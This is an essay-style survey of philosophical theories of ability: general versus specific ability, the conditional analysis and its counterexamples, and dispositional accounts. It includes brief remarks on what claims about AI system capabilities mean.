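# What it means to be able to do something, and what it means for an AI system

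## What a claim of ability says

When a speaker says that someone can swim or is able to speak French, the speaker ascribes an ability to her. Philosophers and linguists disagree about what makes such a statement true. People now talk the same way about AI systems, using "can" in several senses. For example, they might say of one chatbot that it can write a working program, that it can give a different answer each time, and that it can use the web.

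Someone who makes the remark about the program credits the chatbot with a power. The remark about the answers concerns a possibility. The chatbot may reply differently when asked the same question twice, but nobody thinks it has accomplished anything by varying its replies. "It can use the web" is most naturally about permission, meaning that the people who run the chatbot have given it access. Permission doesn't guarantee power, since a chatbot with web access may be hopeless at finding anything there.

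"Can" has the same range of uses when we talk about human beings. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, lists "Careful, you can trip here" and "Ann cannot be the murderer" among the sentences that contain "can" but have nothing to do with anyone's ability. The remark about the program uses the agentive "can", which concerns what is within a subject's own power. Theories of ability deal only with that use. An AI system's ability in this sense is usually called a "capability".

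*Abilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010) defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. A glass is disposed to break, but it has no abilities because it is not an agent. Speaking a sentence of French is an action, while understanding one usually is not, so on this definition only the power to speak French is an ability. Jaster also includes "non-agentive" abilities, such as hearing and digesting. Both accounts treat abilities to act as the central case. Whether a machine is enough of an agent to have them is a separate question.

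The philosophical debate about ability grew largely out of the problem of free will. If the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens, could anyone ever have done otherwise? Jaster points out that nobody can answer this without some understanding of what it is to be able to do something.

### General and specific ability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a trained tennis player to distinguish general ability from specific ability. A subject keeps a general ability even when present circumstances prevent its use, but has a specific ability only when in a position to do the thing here and now, with nothing missing. When the player stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball, and nothing prevents her from serving, she has both. When she is miles from any court, with no racquet or ball, she has only the general ability, so she is still able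 to serve in one sense but not in another, equally good sense.

A person can lose a specific ability because of their own condition as well as because they lack equipment. Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, mentions Chip, who may be able to cook although he has no cooking equipment to hand, and Sally, who may be able to sing although she freezes whenever her aunt is present. Sally's own condition is part of what stops her. Jaster takes specific ability, as most authors use the term, to require both an opportunity and a subject in a fit state to use it, so a broken leg removes the specific ability to ride a bike just as the lack of a bike does.

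J. L. Austin had already noticed that "can" varies in meaning in this way. Sometimes it ascribes an ability and leaves the opportunity open, sometimes only the opportunity, and sometimes both, which Austin called the "all-in" sense. *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle 2022) adds that "able" behaves the same way. For example, a British citizen is able to apply for a British passport even if he would fill in the form incorrectly.

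### Control, inner make-up and range

If someone rolls a fair die and gets a six, she was able to roll a six, in the sense that anyone is able to do what they in fact do. Alfred Mele (2003) called this a simple ability and contrasted it with an intentional ability, which requires the agent to have some control over the outcome. Nobody has that control when throwing a fair die honestly. Philosophers disagree about how much control an intentional ability requires, and it may well be a matter of degree. Matthew Mandelkern (2024) has questioned whether "able" has a sense that requires control at all.

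Kadri Vihvelin's book *Causes, Laws, and Free Will* (2013) draws a different distinction, between narrow and wide ability. Someone has the narrow ability to do something if they have the skill and the physical and psychological capacity to use it. Wide ability also requires means, opportunity and the absence of outside obstacles. Franklin, in a review of the book, illustrates the distinction with cyclists. An expert who breaks both legs keeps the skill but loses the narrow ability. A healthy expert with no bike for hundreds of miles has the narrow ability but not the wide one. An outside obstacle can also be a person. In an example from Clarke's *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, a guitarist lacks the wide ability to play if a bully will tackle her the moment she reaches for the guitar.

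Vihvelin holds that narrow abilities depend only on what the subject is like inside, so two people who are exact inner duplicates, under the same laws of nature, have the same narrow abilities wherever they are. Narrow abilities are different from general ones. A cyclist who breaks her legs keeps her skill, which for Vihvelin is enough for a general ability to ride, but she lacks the narrow ability until her legs heal.

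Abilities also differ in how many circumstances they work in. In *Abilities to do otherwise* (2015), Kittle imagines Ann, who wants to take her frail father Julian out for coffee and asks her brother whether Julian can walk. She wants to know whether he can manage less than fifty metres on the flat, from the door to the car, not whether he can walk for forty minutes or up a steep hill, which would be beyond him. Kittle concludes that "the ability to walk" doesn't pick out one ability until a speaker attaches a set of circumstances to it. Different sets give different abilities, some usable almost anywhere and some hardly anywhere.

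This is easy to confuse with the contrast in the tennis example. Kittle separates the two with a story about people who memorise shuffled packs of cards. Marvin can do it only while listening to one particular song, while Margot can do it to any music, but neither can do it in silence. When no music is playing, neither is in a position to memorise the cards, so both lack the specific ability but still have a general one. Margot's general ability works in many more circumstances than Marvin's, and that difference doesn't depend on who has the opportunity at the moment.

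If people may attach any circumstances they like to an ability, abilities may seem too easy to claim. A mediocre tennis player could claim to be able to beat a grand slam champion, provided that the champion is under anaesthetic, lame and seriously ill. Kittle accepts that the mediocre player has this peculiar ability, which someone who has never held a racquet lacks. But it is different from the ability to beat the champion, and having it is no evidence of having the other. This seems right, and it means that a report of an ability is incomplete until the circumstances are clear. Someone who announces that a language model can solve a certain kind of problem, after trying only one carefully worded prompt, may have found a similarly peculiar ability that depends on the wording of that prompt.

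Authors do not agree on any of these terms, and "specific" is the most confusing. Mele and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy use it for being in a position to act now. Kittle uses it for an ability that works in few circumstances, and uses "particular" for what they call "specific". Tony Honoré and Bernard Berofsky use their own pairs of terms.

| Author | Ability that survives a lack of opportunity | Being in a position to act now |
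|---|---|---|
| Austin | "can" of ability only | "all-in" ability |
| Honoré | general | particular |
| Mele | general | specific |
| Berofsky | type | token |
| Whittle | global | local |
| Vihvelin | skill; narrow ability | wide ability |
| Kittle | general (whether "generic" or "specific" in range) | particular |

The rows do not match perfectly. Whittle presents her pair as a contrast between what someone can do across many different situations and what they can do in their current one. Kittle objects that both abilities, as Whittle defines them, are general, because neither requires the right circumstances to actually be in place.

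Most abilities come in degrees. Jaster distinguishes the quality of a performance, which is how people usually rank pianists, from reliability, which is how they rank archers, by how often they hit the target. How good or reliable someone must be before we can say she "can" do something depends on the conversation. A person who drives very badly may truthfully say that she can drive when a car needs moving across an empty car park, and truthfully deny it when the same car has to cross a crowded city. Two people may therefore both be right even when they seem to contradict each other about what someone can do.

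### Possible worlds and counterfactual conditionals

People have abilities they are not using, so a statement about ability concerns more than what actually happens. Philosophers usually explain this extra part using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be, and the actual world is one of them. David Lewis thought the others were just as real as ours, but most philosophers regard them as abstract objects or as a useful device. The theory of ability is compatible with any of these views.

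In the widest sense, something is possible if it happens in at least one possible world. This sense is far too broad for ability, since almost anyone does almost anything in some possible world. Speakers normally hold some facts fixed, and the accessible worlds are the ones that agree with those facts. If speakers hold fixed only the tennis player's training and physique, she serves in some accessible worlds, but if they also hold fixed that she has no racquet and is miles from a court, she serves in none.

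A counterfactual conditional is a statement of what would happen if something were the case, such as "if she tried to serve, the ball would go in". Robert Stalnaker (1968) and Lewis (1973) supplied what is now the standard account of when such statements are true. Leaving aside conditions that could not possibly hold, it fits on one line:

"If A were the case, C would be the case" is true if and only if C is true in the worlds most similar to the actual world among those where A is true.

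Jaster gives the example of birds. If birds had no feathers, they would be cold in winter, but they would not wear sweaters. There are possible worlds where featherless birds wear sweaters, but those worlds are much less like ours than worlds where featherless birds don't.

The one-line version simplifies by assuming that there are always some worlds most similar to ours, which Lewis denied. If the supposition is "if I were taller", then for any world in which the speaker is slightly taller, there is another in which the difference is smaller still. Lewis therefore asked whether some world where A and C are both true is closer to ours than every world where A is true and C is false. For most purposes the two versions give the same result.

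On the standard account, no world is as similar to the actual world as the actual world itself, so when A is true, only the actual outcome counts. If the tennis player tries to serve and hits the net, then "if she tried to serve, the ball would go in" is false of her on that occasion, however good she is. This is awkward for the view that being able to do something is simply a matter of whether one would do it if one tried.

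### Competence and performance

Linguists also separate what someone can do from what she does. *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (Noam Chomsky, 1965) distinguishes competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, from performance, her use of it on particular occasions. Tired speakers sometimes forget how a sentence began or say the wrong word, but these mistakes don't mean that they don't know the grammar. Performance depends on memory and attention, among other things, as well as competence. Linguists can observe only performance, so they have to infer competence from it.

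The terms have since spread well beyond grammar, and "competence" often means any underlying capacity that may or may not show in behaviour. Vihvelin uses it in roughly that way when she writes, in a passage Clarke quotes, that a native speaker of English does not lose her linguistic competence when she has laryngitis. Competence in this sense is a general ability. In Chomsky's own sense it is a kind of knowledge, and philosophers dispute whether knowing how to do something brings the ability to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a retired ski instructor who is no longer physically able to ski down the slopes but can still teach others. She seems to know how to ski without being able to. Philosophers who think that knowing how does bring ability reply that she is still able to ski in a general sense, because she would succeed in suitable circumstances, even if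 those circumstances no longer hold.

### Two tests for an account of ability

An account of ability should classify clear cases correctly. It can fail by implying that people have too few abilities. Aristotle attributed to the Megarians, a rival school, the view that a builder is capable of building only while he is building, which would mean that he loses the ability whenever he stops. An account can also imply that people have too many abilities, for example that they are able to do whatever is possible in the widest sense. The original 2010 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats both errors as disqualifying for any theory that aims to respect ordinary judgment. Jaster notes that nobody needs a complete list of who can do what. It is enough that some cases are beyond dispute (no human can fly faster than light, and most people can make sounds), and a theory may classify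 the unclear cases either way.

An account of ability should also explain how an unexercised ability differs from a missing one. If two people sit in silence on a train and only one of them speaks French, their behaviour doesn't show which one. Watching them for longer may not show it either, because some abilities are never used. Jaster is able to run round a tree in a sombrero while singing the national anthem, but presumes that she never will. So having an ability can't simply be a matter of what someone has done or will do.

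Failures raise the same problem in a harder form. Kittle describes Marty, who memorises packs of cards well in quiet rooms but fails whenever there is much background noise. If Marty plans to enter a memory competition, a friend who hears him fail during a noisy practice session should not advise him to withdraw, because the noise interfered with an ability he has. But if he plans to use his memory in a casino, he needs an ability that holds up in noise, and the same failure is a sign that he lacks it.

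## Ability as succeeding if one tries

The obvious way to find out which of the two silent people on the train speaks French is to have each of them try to speak it. The best-known theory of ability turns this test into a definition. On this theory, being able to do something means that one would do it if one tried.

### From Hume to the formula

David Hume gave an early version of this view in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), where he wanted to show that free action is compatible with causal necessity. He argued that liberty can only be a power to act or not to act as the will decides. If we choose to stay at rest, we may, and if we choose to move, we may. He called this "hypothetical liberty" and thought everyone has it except prisoners in chains.

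G. E. Moore took up the idea in *Ethics* (1912). He says that one morning he could have walked a mile in twenty minutes but could not have run two miles in five, and he did neither. Moore suggested that the difference is that he would have walked the mile if he had chosen to, but would have failed to run the two miles even if he had chosen to. This is true even if everything that happens has a cause that makes it inevitable, because a different choice would have been a different cause. So Moore could accept determinism and still hold that people could often have done what they did not do.

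Moore offered this account only for the specific abilities that bear on free will. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, recounts how later philosophers widened it to cover all abilities and argued about the verb. "Choose" had obvious drawbacks, since people do many things without choosing to first, and stopping to choose can disrupt a skilled performance. Other candidates were "will", "want", "wish" and "intend", but most philosophers settled on "try". The result is known as the conditional analysis:

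S is able to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

According to the formula, anyone who has the ability would succeed if she tried, and anyone who would succeed if she tried has the ability. On this view, the conditional is both necessary and sufficient for ability.

Another advantage of "try" is that it requires few assumptions about what actions are. A formula with "intend" works only if an intention accompanies every action, which is open to doubt. Kittle uses Brian O'Shaughnessy's account of trying (1973) to show how "try" avoids this assumption. On this account, to try to do A is to do, on purpose, whatever one thinks A requires, provided that the rest of the world cooperates. Trying is then the action itself, described in a way that leaves open whether it succeeds, rather than a separate mental event that comes before the action.

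The formula sorts ordinary cases well. A sleeping builder would build if he tried, so the formula implies that he keeps his ability while asleep, contrary to what the Megarians thought. Nobody would run two miles in five minutes however hard they tried, so it also correctly implies that nobody is able to. The formula explains ability without itself using "can" or "able". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that those who reject the formula still have to explain why it comes so close to the truth.

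### "I can if I choose"

J. L. Austin attacked Moore's version in a lecture, "Ifs and Cans" (1956). Moore had treated "I could have" sometimes as short for "I could have if I had chosen" and sometimes as meaning "I would have if I had chosen", without distinguishing the two. Both add an if-clause, but only the second replaces the word "could".

Austin objects that the "if" in "I can if I choose" is not the "if" of an ordinary conditional. "If I run, I pant" implies, by contraposition, that if I am not panting, I am not running. It does not imply that I am panting. From "I can if I choose", one would infer that I can, whether or not I choose to, but not that if I cannot, I do not choose to. The word "can" does not explain this difference, because "I can squeeze through if I am thin enough" supports the same kinds of inference as the sentence about panting.

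Austin compares "I can if I choose" with "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them". The biscuits are there whether or not the hearer wants them, and if there were none, it would not follow that she didn't want any. In the same way, someone who says "I can if I choose" asserts outright that she can, and leaves open whether she will choose to.

This removes some apparent evidence for conditional theories, but it doesn't refute the formula, which isn't about the phrase "can if I choose". Austin accepts that the meaning of "can" might still include a conditional, and he finds some plausibility in "I shall succeed if I try".

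Austin objects more strongly to "would have if I had chosen". A man who says he would have run a mile if he had chosen to is boasting that he carries out his decisions, which is a claim about his character more than his powers. What people would do also depends on their motives. Someone who read *Emma* two days ago and is rereading it today could certainly have read it yesterday, but it is far from clear that he would have. The objection is weaker against "try", and Austin notes that motives may be irrelevant to what a man would have done if he had tried.

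Another of Austin's targets was an argument by P. H. Nowell-Smith. It would be odd to say that Smith has the ability to run a mile, the opportunity, and a stronger motive for doing so than for doing anything else, and yet does not run it. Nowell-Smith concluded that "Smith can run a mile" means that Smith will run it if he has the opportunity and the motive. Austin replied that the premise supports only half of this:

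If Smith has the ability, then, if he has the opportunity and the motive, he will run.

It does not follow, conversely, that anyone who would run given the opportunity and the motive has the ability. The same argument would also prove that "Smith has the opportunity" means that he will run if he has the ability and the motive, which is absurd. So even a conditional that is true of everyone with an ability may not define that ability.

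### The missed putt

Austin's best-known counterexample is in a footnote. He misses a very short putt and kicks himself, because he could have holed it. With any good golfer in his place, the argument runs as follows:

1. The golfer was able to hole that putt.
2. She tried to hole it.
3. She missed.
4. When someone does try, "she would succeed if she tried" is true only if she actually succeeds.
5. So the conditional was false of her, although she had the ability.

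If this is right, the conditional is not necessary for ability. Step 4 relies on the standard account of counterfactuals, on which only the actual outcome counts once someone has tried. Robert Nozick (1981) rejected that part of the account and wanted to consider a few very similar worlds too, in some of which the ball might drop. But as Jaster points out, the actual world would still count, and the conditional requires success in every world that counts.

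Defenders of the formula can reply that it concerns only specific ability. The golfer still has a general ability to hole short putts despite the miss, but on this occasion she lacked the specific ability, just as the formula implies. Step 1 seems true only because we are thinking of the general ability. Moore's account was about specific abilities from the start, so this reply is not an arbitrary retreat.

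Austin had tried to block this reply by insisting that he meant the conditions exactly as they were, not how he usually putts. Someone might object that something must have caused the miss and made him unable to succeed. Austin answered that this objection comes from a modern belief that everything has an explanation, whereas an ability, as ordinarily understood, can sometimes fail for no reason.

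The case doesn't need anything so controversial. Suppose that a slight tremor in the wrist caused the miss. The golfer still had a ball, a putter, a clear line and a sound body, so it is hard to say what else she needed to be in a position to hole the putt. Jaster asks the same question about someone who usually hits the bull's eye but misses in perfectly favourable conditions. We can deny that this person had the specific ability only if we count every detail of the situation, however small or random. Jaster accepts that some abilities are that specific, but thinks that many we rightly call specific are compatible with a miss. That seems right, so the reply saves the formula only for abilities so specific that any failed attempt shows the person lacked them.

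It also doesn't explain general ability. A gymnast on a rocking boat would fall over if she tried to do a handstand, but she hasn't lost the general ability to do one. The formula doesn't account for reliability either. Jaster imagines two meteorologists, Fred, whose method gets 99 percent of weather patterns right, and Ted, whose method gets 45 percent wrong. On a day when both methods work, each would predict the weather correctly if he tried, so the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

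Bruce Aune (1963) tried to strengthen the if-clause by adding that nothing interferes with the attempt. The gymnast would do a handstand if she tried and nothing interfered. Jaster doubts that anyone can say what counts as interference. A cramp, a panic attack, tied legs or a crowded pool can stop a good swimmer from swimming, and they seem to have nothing in common except that they stop her. But if "nothing interferes" only means "nothing stops her from succeeding", the analysis implies that everyone is able to do everything.

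The addition also undermines the reply about specific ability. Nowell-Smith had said that Smith could have read *Emma* last night if he would have read it given a copy, working eyes and a strong enough wish to. Austin observed that this may be true of a blind man in a house with no copy, who could not have read it. A specific ability requires the favourable conditions to actually hold, but Nowell-Smith's test can be met when they don't.

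### The red sweets

Roderick Chisholm (1966) and Keith Lehrer (1968) attacked the formula's other claim, that the conditional is sufficient for ability. In Lehrer's example, someone offers a woman a bowl of small red sweets. She has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind her of drops of blood, and she doesn't take one. If she had tried, she would have succeeded, since the bowl is within reach and there is nothing wrong with her arm. But her aversion makes her unable to try, and she cannot take a sweet without trying to. So she is unable to take one, even though the conditional is true of her.

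The conditional is true because of what happens in the most similar worlds where she tries to take a sweet. Her aversion prevents her from trying, so in those worlds it must be gone or much weaker, and nothing stops her from taking one. By this formula, she counts as able to take a sweet because of what she does in worlds where she is free of the aversion that makes her unable to.

The formula is supposed to state what ability is, so a consistent story in which the conditional is true and the ability is missing refutes it, even if no one really has this aversion. The story also doesn't depend on whether determinism is true, so both sides in the dispute about free will can accept it.

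A defender could say that the formula describes only non-psychological ability. Hume might have been content with that, since the woman is not in chains. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the formula was meant to capture the ordinary notion of ability, which includes psychological requirements as well as physical ones.

Jaster thinks phobias are not the best examples, because it is unclear whether they prevent people from forming the motive or only from acting on it. Comatose patients, an example from Peter van Inwagen, are clearer. A comatose woman cannot raise her arm, but in the most similar worlds where she tries to, she is awake and her arm goes up. If she is a famous juggler, she can still juggle in one good sense, but in an equally good sense she can't, and the formula doesn't capture that second sense. She lacks the specific ability, so limiting the formula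 to specific abilities, which was meant to handle the missed putt, makes this objection worse.

We could add a second requirement, that the person must be able to try. This gives the right answer about the sweets and the coma, but it is circular, because it uses the word "able" to explain what "able" means. We could instead apply the formula again and say that the woman is able to try if she would try if she tried to try. Moore had made a similar suggestion about choosing to choose. But then we would have to explain what it means to be able to try to try, and so on without end.

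Chisholm (1967) found an extra requirement that avoids the word, namely that there must be no sufficient cause of the person's not trying. This correctly rules out the woman with the aversion. But if determinism is true, there is a sufficient cause every time someone doesn't try, so nobody could ever have done anything that they did not try to do. Followers of Hume and Moore had adopted a conditional theory to avoid that conclusion.

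### Desires and beliefs in place of trying

In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Donald Davidson traced the problem to the verb "try". Trying is something people do, so it always makes sense to ask whether someone could have tried. He therefore proposed that the if-clause should not contain a verb of action, or any other verb that lets this question arise. In his version, a person can do something intentionally if she does it whenever she has desires and beliefs that rationalise it. For example, wanting a red sweet and believing that reaching into the bowl is a way to get one would rationalise reaching into the bowl. Having a desire is not an action, so the question seems not to arise.

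The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the problem comes back in another form. If the woman wanted a red sweet and believed she could get one by reaching into the bowl, she would take one, so Davidson's conditional is true of her. But her aversion makes her incapable of wanting one, so she is still unable to take one intentionally. We then have to ask whether she could have wanted to, which is no easier than asking whether she could have tried.

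Suppose a different woman longs for a sweet but freezes with her hand above the bowl. Davidson's formula correctly counts her as unable to take one, since she has the right desire and belief and still does not take it. But the formula fails for Jaster's brainwashed cult member, who would leave if she wanted to but cannot want to. A comatose patient likewise cannot want, intend or choose to raise her arm.

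### Acts that trying spoils

Suppose a woman dances gracefully when she is absorbed in the music, but becomes stiff as soon as she tries to be graceful. She is able to dance gracefully, and does so most weekends, but she wouldn't if she tried to. This is another case in which someone has an ability even though the conditional is false. Trying reliably causes her to fail, whereas the golfer failed through bad luck.

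Athletes have a milder form of the same problem. Kittle mentions a tennis professional who plays worse when she pays too much attention to her stroke. A defender of the formula can answer that the professional is trying the whole time, in O'Shaughnessy's sense, and only has to avoid trying too hard. This answer doesn't work for the dancer, because aiming at grace at all makes her fail.

In a more extreme case from Jaster, most people are able to read street signs unintentionally, but nobody can succeed by intending to read them unintentionally, since the reading would then be intentional. Jaster classes this as a non-agentive ability, so a theory of the agentive "can" may leave it out, but the theory has to cover the dancer because dancing is an action.

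Chisholm (1964) had already suggested a change that helps her. It allows the person to try one thing and do another:

S is able to do A if and only if there is some B such that S would do A if S tried to do B.

The more recent act conditional analysis also explains ability by what someone would do if they tried. It counts the dancer as able to dance gracefully because she would do so if she tried to follow the music. However, it still wrongly counts the comatose patient as able to raise her arm, because she would raise it if she tried.

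### The verb or the conditional

The word "tried" causes the problem in the dancer's case, and giving her something else to try fixes it. The word also causes a problem when the subject cannot try anything. Moore took "the ship could have gone faster" to mean that it would have gone faster if its officers had chosen. Austin pointed out that this changes both the subject and the verb, since the officers choose to make the ship go faster, not to go faster themselves. Kittle adds the example of a particle detector that is able to detect the Higgs boson. Anyone who applies the formula to a language model must likewise say what would count as trying.

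Changing the verb does not help with the other two objections. The golfer wanted, intended and chose to hole the putt, as well as trying to, so the conditional is false with any of these verbs. For the comatose patient, it is true with any of them. The problem is the conditional itself, because its truth depends only on the most similar worlds in which the if-clause is true. Those worlds include the tremor that spoiled the golfer's single stroke, which should be set aside. They also leave out the patient's coma, which should be kept, because she has to be awake before she can try.

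Fixing one of these defects doesn't necessarily fix the other. A theory based on how the golfer does over many attempts would allow for a single miss, but it would still count the patient as able to raise her arm unless it also required that she be able to try. Philosophers who explain abilities as dispositions hope to do better, partly because the simple conditional account of fragility fails in similar ways.

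The same diagnosis explains why the formula seems nearly right. Usually nothing prevents people from trying, and if they tried now, the result would be typical of their attempts. The French speaker on the train is awake and willing to talk, and if she tried to speak French, she would do about as well as usual.

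## Ability as a power: dispositions, potentialities and options

A glass can be fragile even if it never leaves the shelf, just as the French speaker on the train keeps her French while she sits in silence. Fragility is a disposition, a property that consists in how a thing would behave under certain conditions. The obvious definition of it looks very much like the conditional analysis of ability:

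A glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it.

Many philosophers now reject this definition because of counterexamples from the 1990s. If a simple conditional fails even for a glass, the missed putt and the red sweets may show only a problem with using conditionals as definitions, and abilities could still be dispositions of some kind.

### Finks and masks

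The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a crystal glass that would turn into steel if anyone were about to strike it. The glass is fragile now, but it wouldn't break if struck, because by then it would be steel. Following C. B. Martin (1994), philosophers call whatever would remove a disposition in this way a fink. Finks can also work in reverse, by adding a disposition. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster 2017) mentions a dead wire with a device that would switch it on as soon as anyone touched it. The wire is not disposed to conduct electricity when touched, but it would conduct if someone touched it.

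Mark Johnston (1992) described a more familiar kind of interference, which he called masking. A glass packed with styrofoam wouldn't break if someone struck it, although it is as fragile as ever. Unlike a fink, which changes the glass itself, a mask stops the glass from breaking without making it less fragile. There are also mimics, such as an explosive that would shatter a sturdy brick at the first knock.

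These cases resemble the counterexamples to the conditional analysis of ability. Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* compares the golfer who misses an easy putt to the packed glass, because something interferes with an ability she still has. The woman who cannot take a red sweet is more like the dead wire, because she lacks an ability she would gain if she tried. So a theory of dispositions that can handle finks and masks might also handle these counterexamples.

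### Fara, Smith and Vihvelin

Three philosophers developed this idea, which Randolph Clarke (2009) named the "new dispositionalism". Michael Fara's version (2008) is the simplest:

S is able to do A in circumstances C if and only if S has the disposition to do A when, in C, S tries to do A.

Fara replaces "would do A if" with "has the disposition to do A when", and a thing can keep a disposition even when something masks it, or stops it from showing. The rocking boat only masks the gymnast's disposition to do a handstand when she tries, so she keeps her ability. Fara doesn't explain dispositions with a conditional either. He relies on statements about what a thing generally does, such as "wood burns when heated", which remains true even though wood doesn't burn in a vacuum chamber.

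Michael Smith, in *Rational Capacities* (2003), starts from a question about responsibility. We blame people for failing to use a capacity they have, but not for lacking it, so we need to know how the two differ. Hieronymi (2007), in *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame*, retells Smith's main example. During a philosophical argument, John fails to answer his opponent's question. In one version, the answer comes to him on the drive home, and he realises he should have thought of it. In another, he learns it only by reading some papers that evening. Smith thinks "Blanking John" could have given the answer during the argument, while "Ignorant John" could not.

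Smith rejects the natural suggestion that Blanking John came closer to answering, because Ignorant John's brain might have needed an even smaller change for the answer to pop into his head by a fluke. No single possibility, however close, settles who had the capacity. Smith says that capacities show themselves in "whole rafts of possibilities". Blanking John would have answered many slight variations on the question, while Ignorant John would have failed at nearly all of them. Smith adds that the correct answers must have a common underlying explanation. John would lack the capacity if a separate part of his brain produced each answer in response to one exact wording.

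Kadri Vihvelin, unlike Fara, keeps a conditional but makes it more complicated. Her starting point is David Lewis's repair of the definition of fragility (1997). Lewis asked what would happen if someone struck the glass and it kept, for long enough, the inner property that makes it breakable now. The glass that would turn to steel passes this test, because it would break if it kept its present structure. In 2004 Vihvelin applied the same repair to ability, with choosing or trying in place of the blow. Her 2013 version also allows for occasional failure. In slightly simplified form, it is:

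An agent has the narrow ability to do something in response to trying to do it if and only if the agent has some inner property that, together with the attempt, causes the agent to do it in a suitable proportion of test cases where the agent tries and keeps the property for long enough.

A test case is a situation suitable for finding out whether someone has the ability. A test case for riding a bicycle must include a bicycle, somewhere to ride it, and nobody who would knock the rider off. The golfer satisfies this formula despite her miss, because she would hole the putt in most test cases. Vihvelin offers the formula for only one large group of abilities and says that others may be bundles of several dispositions.

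Fara and Vihvelin both treat trying as the trigger, while in Smith's example the trigger is a question. Smith and Vihvelin look for something inside the person that explains a pattern of successes, but Fara's formula includes no such explanation.

### A swimmer tied to a chair

Whittle describes Ben, an excellent swimmer, who watches a child drown in a lake because someone has tied him to a chair. Ben would not swim if he tried, so the simple conditional implies that he can't swim. A dispositionalist can say that the ropes mask his ability, as packing masks the fragility of a glass. He still has whatever makes him swim when he tries in ordinary conditions, and he wouldn't need to learn to swim again if someone cut the ropes.

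Masks can also be partial. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, compares thin and thick bubble wrap, which protect a glass to different degrees, and describes a man who is pushed off balance but can still steer his fall, so the push only partly masks his control over his body. In another of Turyn's examples, a mask and a mimic occur together. Wind blows a skilled golfer's putt off course, and a jet from a sprinkler knocks the ball into the hole. The golfer was able to hole the putt and did hole it, but not through a normal exercise of his ability.

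Fara's phrase "in circumstances C" causes a difficulty in Ben's case because, as Whittle points out, it can be read in two ways. On the first reading, Ben has the ability to swim even while he is tied to a chair. On the second, he lacks the ability to swim-while-tied-to-a-chair, because he would fail in nearly all such situations. The ropes count as a mask only on the first reading, but Whittle argues that the second matters when we ask whether Ben is to blame for the child's death.

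Physical objects raise the same issue. Whittle uses Alexander Bird's example of a safety mechanism that lowers boron rods into a pile of uranium whenever the pile's radioactivity gets too high. The uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but the uranium together with the lowered rods is not. We therefore have to specify the object before we can say what it is disposed to do, and the same is true of AI systems if their capabilities are dispositions.

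### Whether it is up to her

Clarke's main objection (2009) concerns people like Ben. Suppose something would prevent me from doing A if I tried, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to me. I may keep the capacity to do A, but "it is not up to me whether I exercise that capacity" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In one ordinary sense, I am then unable to do A. Clarke concludes that the new dispositionalists have described a capacity but have not captured this sense of ability.

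They can reply that Clarke is talking about specific ability, while their theory is about general ability. Ben has lost only the specific ability to swim. This reply is correct, but it gives up much of the theory's purpose. Smith, Fara and Vihvelin wanted to show that people could have done otherwise even if determinism is true. Whittle notes that their opponents already accept that people would keep general abilities, such as the ability to speak French, if determinism were true.

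Vihvelin has a fuller answer, because she also explains wide ability, which requires friendly surroundings as well as the right dispositions, and Ben's surroundings are clearly unfriendly. But Clarke gives a counterexample in which the obstacle is inside the agent. A bundle of nerves leading to Sam's right shoulder is loose today. It is still connected, but it would disconnect if he tried to raise his arm. If he tried and the nerves stayed connected, his arm would go up, so Vihvelin's formula apparently implies that he has the narrow ability to raise it. Nothing in his surroundings is in the way, so he should have the wide ability too, even though raising his arm is not up to him.

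Sam would fail if he tried to raise his arm, but a dispositionalist could insist that he has a finkish ability, just as the glass that would turn to steel has a finkish fragility. There may be such a sense of "able", and it might interest a doctor who wants to know what is wrong with Sam, but it doesn't help Sam himself. Lewis's repair for fragility ignores a change that the test itself would cause, and anyone who wants to know what Sam can do now has to take that change into account.

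Clarke also has a more general worry about whether dispositions can explain how our actions are up to us. Whether a vase breaks depends on how hard someone strikes it, how fragile it is and perhaps chance, but it is never up to the vase. Vihvelin replies that our dispositions are very different from a vase's, since they include dispositions to deliberate, make plans and criticise our own motives. Clarke accepts that these differences matter, but still asks how a collection of dispositions, each of which manifests when triggered, could make anything up to us, and the dispositionalists have not answered this.

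### When the agent cannot try

The comatose patient is still a problem, because she seems disposed to raise her arm when she tries. Fara argues that she isn't, because she can't try. He compares her to a rubber ball nailed to a wall, which isn't disposed to bounce when dropped because nobody can drop it.

Clarke objected that this makes a ball's bounciness depend on nails, and salt's solubility on whether its container can be opened. The objection seems decisive, because if someone pulls out the nails, the ball will bounce even though the rubber hasn't changed.

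Vihvelin's reply, as Vetter and Jaster adapt it to this case, depends on what the coma has done. If it has disabled the mechanism that raises the patient's arm when she tries, she has lost both the disposition and the ability. If it only prevents her from trying, she keeps the disposition, and whether we should call her able depends on what we mean by "able" in that conversation. Sometimes we mean having a larger bundle of dispositions, including those to form intentions and to choose for reasons, and she may lack some of these.

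Vetter and Jaster think this only moves the problem. They imagine a coma that prevents the patient from having any thoughts or desires, but leaves intact every mechanism that would lead her from one thought or desire to the next. She keeps all her dispositions for mental arithmetic, yet in a legitimate sense she is unable to add 279 and 315 in her head. A disposition can survive even if nothing can ever trigger it, but ability, in at least one important sense, requires that the agent can start the action.

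The problem also arises for people who are awake and healthy. Clarke's example is a medieval knight who is unable to look for an iPhone because he has no idea what one is. He probably would look for one if he tried, but he can't try.

Other abilities are a problem because trying is the wrong trigger for them. Vetter describes a brilliant poet who can sit at her desk for days without writing a line, and then a poem comes to her while she is washing the dishes. Fara would say that going off to do the dishes can be her way of trying. On his view, one can try to do something by putting oneself in circumstances that help, as when someone tries to fall asleep by doing long division in their head. Vetter replies that this makes trying too easy. Getting on a trampoline would put her in circumstances that help her jump three metres high, but she is not able to jump that high.

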